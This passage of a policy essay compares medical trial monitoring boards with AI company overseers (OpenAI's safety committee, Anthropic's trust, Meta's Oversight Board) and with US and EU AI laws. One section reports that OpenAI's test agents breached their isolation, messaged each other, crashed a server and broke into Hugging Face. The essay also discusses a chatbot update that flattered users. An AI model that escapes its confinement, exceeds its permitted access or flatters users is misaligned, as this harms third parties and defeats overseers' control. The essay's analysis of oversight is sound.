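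Members of an advisory board have some protection from lawsuits because the company makes the final decision. If the board's decisions were binding, members would share responsibility for the result, and a customer who lost money might sue them. The company could promise not to sue members for honest mistakes and agree to cover claims by others, with exceptions for fraud or for members who used the pause to help a competitor. Without such protection, members would have a personal reason to let doubtful updates continue, because a canceled launch is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than harm to a few unidentified users.

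## Oversight bodies and laws that already exist for AI

Some AI companies already have overseers with more formal power than a medical monitoring board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, whereas a medical board can only advise a sponsor to stop a trial. OpenAI also has an outside council on well-being. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta about individual posts on its platforms.

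| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical monitoring board | Usually the sponsor | Outcomes by arm during the trial | Nothing directly | Usually nothing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Management's safety briefings and whatever else it requests | Model releases | Nothing routinely |
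| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Whatever OpenAI shows it | Nothing | Nothing routinely |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Notice of certain major company actions | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors | Very little |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Its own members and a trust that Meta funds | Disputed posts and Meta's answers to questions | Meta's decision on a single post | Reasoned decisions and recommendations |

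### A committee that can halt a release

OpenAI announced its committee in May 2024, with chief executive Sam Altman among the members. He left later that year, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to The Decoder, the other members were then the chief executive of Quora, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases.

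The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

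The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests. The agreement has a state government's backing, which a medical board's charter rarely has. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes over the agreement.

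It is much less clear whether these powers cover an update that makes a chatbot more flattering. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers at two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Help with building a weapon obviously counts, but an update that makes lonely people lonelier might not. OpenAI (2025) describes the committee as overseeing "major model releases," and a new system prompt may not count as a release at all. The flattering GPT-4o update might not have qualified either, because the company expected it to be subtle.

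Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested two release delays and had caused others by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Outsiders still don't know which models it delayed or why.

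Medical boards also keep their discussions secret, but mainly to protect the trial, and FDA can ask for the minutes once the trial ends. OpenAI's committee has no equivalent date on which its reasons become available. The company must report publicly at least once a year on progress toward its mission, but the agreement doesn't require that report to cover the committee's decisions.

### What the committee did during the 2026 incidents

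In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a September audit, Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence from OpenAI's technical report and other accounts. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

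About 700 agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Nobody has publicly established whether the committee knew about any of the earlier warnings. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could presumably have stopped the test if someone had told it. Its first publicly known role came afterward, when OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site retelling a TechCrunch report, said in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents.

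A break-in by AI agents is very different from a chatbot that flatters people, but in both cases employees noticed something odd and the people around them decided to carry on. A committee that relies on management's briefings will tend to hear about such problems after management has recognized them.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. The campaign opposed OpenAI's reorganization, so it isn't neutral, but it credits the committee with using its power to delay releases. Members of a medical monitoring board are also part-time, but a reporting statistician brings them the results for each trial arm before every meeting. A similar analyst would probably help OpenAI's committee more than another legal power would.

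The committee gained technical expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, so he is well placed to ask what a new reward signal might do. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave that risk as his reason for joining, and attention to it may leave the committee little time to consider how a chatbot talks to users.

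### The experts OpenAI already consults

In October 2025, OpenAI appointed eight researchers and clinicians to an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. They study subjects such as mental health, child development and the effects of technology on its users, so they have much of the expertise a chatbot's monitoring board would need. But the council advises on what healthy use of AI looks like, and OpenAI said in its announcement that it remained responsible for its own decisions. It did not announce that members could see test results by arm or delay an update. If OpenAI gave the council those results and added a statistician, the council would have most of what a monitoring board needs.

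OpenAI has gone further in giving outsiders access to its models. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They have a secure workspace on site, and the arrangement includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

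Two months earlier, more than 100 people had signed an open letter on such arrangements, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on their findings. They also asked that evaluators have full editorial control over their reports. These conditions resemble those for medical monitoring boards.

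The assessors, though, examine a model and the company's precautions, while a monitoring board examines what happened to the people who used the model. An assessor might well discover that a new version flatters users, but finding out whether those users became more isolated over three months would require following them and comparing them with users of the old version.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its public mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. Through a special class of shares, they choose some of the company's directors. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the board.

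The trustees have a great deal of power over Anthropic but almost none over a particular update. If they thought the company was releasing harmful changes, they could replace directors, who could replace managers, who could change the release process. Nothing in Anthropic's public description of the trust suggests that trustees review changes like the new default setting that made Claude Code worse for nearly five weeks.

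Yoshino and Lemos call the trust "genuinely innovative" but criticize its secrecy. Its governing agreement is not public, and shareholders keep powers to override the trust that few outsiders understand. They also object to the trustees' one-year terms. Such short terms are less worrying because the other trustees, rather than the company, decide whether to renew them. But a trustee who expects to leave within months has little time to learn how the company works.

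### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest public record of any of these bodies. Meta, then called Facebook, announced it in 2018, after scandals over privacy, election interference and the company's role in human rights abuses. The Board took its first cases in 2020 and had 20 members from around the world in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026). Meta must obey the Board's decisions about whether a particular post stays up. It may reject the Board's broader recommendations but must respond to them publicly.

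Board members Yoshino and Lemos say the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025. If the Board's percentage applies to that total, Meta has adopted about 245 at least in part.

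The phrase "in whole or in part" makes that figure hard to interpret, because a company that accepted every minor request and a diluted version of every major one would score 100%. Some of the changes were substantial, however. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues credit the Board with getting Meta to tell users which rule they have broken and to create a protocol for crises such as wars and riots. As the Board's co-chairs, they have reason to emphasize its successes.

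Meta gave some prominent users an extra review before removing their posts. While awaiting that review, posts Meta had already identified as breaking its rules could stay up for days, which was when most people saw them. Meta's Oversight Board recommended taking such posts down during the review. A company makes the same mistake if it keeps expanding a suspect AI update, rather than pausing it, until its experts reach a conclusion.

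Critics mostly complain about the Board's reach. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, a news report, notes that the Board decides a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives and can take months, though it has a faster procedure. Its 200 decisions since 2020 work out to about three a month. The report adds that Meta has always controlled how much influence the Board has and seemed to be reconsidering the relationship. The Board has announced additional funding from Meta and welcomed the company's continued support.

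### Should AI companies copy it?

Several members of the Board argued in 2026 that AI companies need something similar. Yoshino and Lemos made the fullest case in July. They wrote that legislators are too slow to keep up with AI, so companies should also submit to overseers who can make binding decisions. Under their proposal, the overseers would publish their reasoning and apply standards that the company can't change at will. To keep the overseers independent, the company would give them funding it can't take back and let them control their own membership. They would serve fixed terms and could be removed only for cause.

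Suzanne Nossel, another member, focused on what users can do when a chatbot treats them badly. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she criticized the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have for offering users no appeal and no outside review. She also warned that a chatbot designed to be likable may serve the company's profits more than its users, which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o. In September, she drew on her time at the Board again in *Tying Tech to the Mast* to consider what AI oversight would require. On October 1, the Board addressed AI developers directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

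All of these advocates belong to the Board, and working with another company could bring it money and credibility. The Board has already started to look beyond Meta with its July study of other companies' models, which Bell (2026) reported on in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The advocates are fairly candid about the Board's limits, though. Nossel calls its powers "sharply limited," and Yoshino and Lemos accept that moderating posts is different from governing AI.

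I think that difference is larger than they allow. A dispute over a post involves a text, a rule and usually a user who is unhappy with the result. An update that makes a model more flattering may affect millions of replies, each of which looks harmless, and the users are delighted with them, so they don't appeal. A panel that read a hundred of these replies could reasonably approve every one and still miss the harm, which would appear only by comparing users of the old and new versions.

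The Board's standards would also be of limited help. The Board relies on international human rights law, which provides a lot of guidance if a chatbot refuses to answer a political question, but no guidance on whether 50 extra mental health crises per million users should stop a rollout. Publishing detailed opinions during a test would also be risky, since users who read that their version seemed harmful might answer the loneliness questionnaire differently.

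Meta's Board is therefore a better model for funding and protecting overseers than for their daily work. Its prepaid trust and Meta's duty to respond publicly would suit a monitoring board, as would publishing decisions once a test is over.

Some critics doubt that any single body could be enough. An article in Just Security notes that OpenAI's committee, whose decisions are secret, did not stop the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The article proposes a mix of oversight boards, watchdog groups, academic labs and user councils. That would give more people a chance to notice harm, but unless one of these groups had the company's data, they would all have to rely on complaints and news stories.

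### Laws in force, or about to be

Most of the new AI laws concern disasters. The table shows how far each one reaches toward the work of a monitoring board.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach ordinary behavior changes? | Does it compel data by arm? | Does it allow a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Only if they create a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| California SB 243 | In force | Partly, for companion chatbots | No | Only through a court |
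| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Hardly | No | No, it relies on fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Hardly | No | Not through the audits |
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Possibly, if they manipulate people and cause serious harm | Not routinely | Yes |

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a cyberattack, a model escaping control or help with a biological weapon. In the hypothetical rollout of a warmer chatbot, a full release would have caused between 6,000 and 53,000 extra mental health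 crises in a month. These would not count as a catastrophic risk under the law, because each crisis would be a separate incident affecting one person.

SB 53 may also have led companies to promise less, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face penalties. In May 2026, OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, alongside an older voluntary one. Not For Private Gain calls the new one "watered-down." The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the new one it only "may" seek their input. If a monitoring board's charter is to be legally binding, the company will probably negotiate for a weaker one.

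New York's law is similar. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits, the first that any state has required of these developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual auditor is closer to a clinical trial's site monitor than to its monitoring board. The audit could confirm that a company followed its procedures, but the company might replace its chatbot's default model several times between audits.

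California's SB 243 most directly addresses the harms that concern a chatbot's board. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that it's time to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue, and a court could order the operator to stop violating the law.

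From July 2027, these operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Referrals are an ambiguous measure of harm, so the state could learn much more by asking for the count in each experimental arm and the number of users who needed a referral.

### Europe's stronger powers

The EU AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The ban covers an AI system's effects as well as its purpose, so good intentions alone wouldn't exempt a company. To apply the ban to flattery, a regulator would still have to show that it was a manipulative technique, that it changed what users did, and that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The harm would be very hard to prove without comparing versions of the system.

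The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information, running its own evaluations of a model, and ordering a company to restrict or withdraw the model.

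This is the closest equivalent to a clinical hold in current AI law. The Commission could presumably ask for A/B test results, including outcomes by arm. But it has to know that a test exists, and nobody routinely sends it interim results. Companies can finish a rollout in two days, while the Commission's investigation of X, under a different law, took about two years to produce a fine.

The EU AI Act borrows from clinical trials in one place, its rules for testing certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Developers need an approved plan and participants' informed consent, and authorities can suspend the test. An ordinary chatbot isn't in this category, so its operator can run an A/B test on millions of Europeans without meeting these requirements.

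American regulators also have some power to demand data. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor their companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The agency can use such orders to obtain internal figures that no company would volunteer. However, the orders cover past conduct, and the agency issues them when it chooses to study an industry rather than whenever a company changes its product.

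### Three federal bills and a weakened testing center

Congress is considering three bills that would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards for companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This rule works well for a new model but badly for a chatbot that keeps changing after release, unless the regulator also defines which later changes need approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could in principle watch an A/B test as it happened,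 but the bill's sponsors are mainly worried about much more dangerous capabilities, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) already assesses the safety of new AI models, but its problems show how fragile such a regulator could be. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8 carried by ABC News, found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

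Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would do little for the public if the center published nothing.

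The FDA's influence over drug companies depends on their belief that it will judge the evidence independently. If companies thought they could settle a safety dispute by calling the White House, they would have less reason to heed a monitoring board that the FDA was supposed to back.

### A flattering update under today's rules

Suppose OpenAI tested another update like the flattering version of GPT-4o in December 2026, and users liked it. The outside assessors might notice the flattery if they happened to be examining that version. The well-being council might object if OpenAI consulted it. The Safety and Security Committee could halt the release if someone told it about the problem and it considered flattery a safety issue. California law would require a protocol for suicidal users if ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot, but the new version could fully comply with that protocol and still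 encourage other users' delusions.

The European Commission could order OpenAI to withdraw the model, but it would probably first hear about the update from public posts, after the rollout was over.

No independent group does the central job of a medical monitoring board for AI. Such a group would regularly compare harm to users of the old and new versions while a change is still being rolled out, with a limit agreed in advance for when the rollout should stop.
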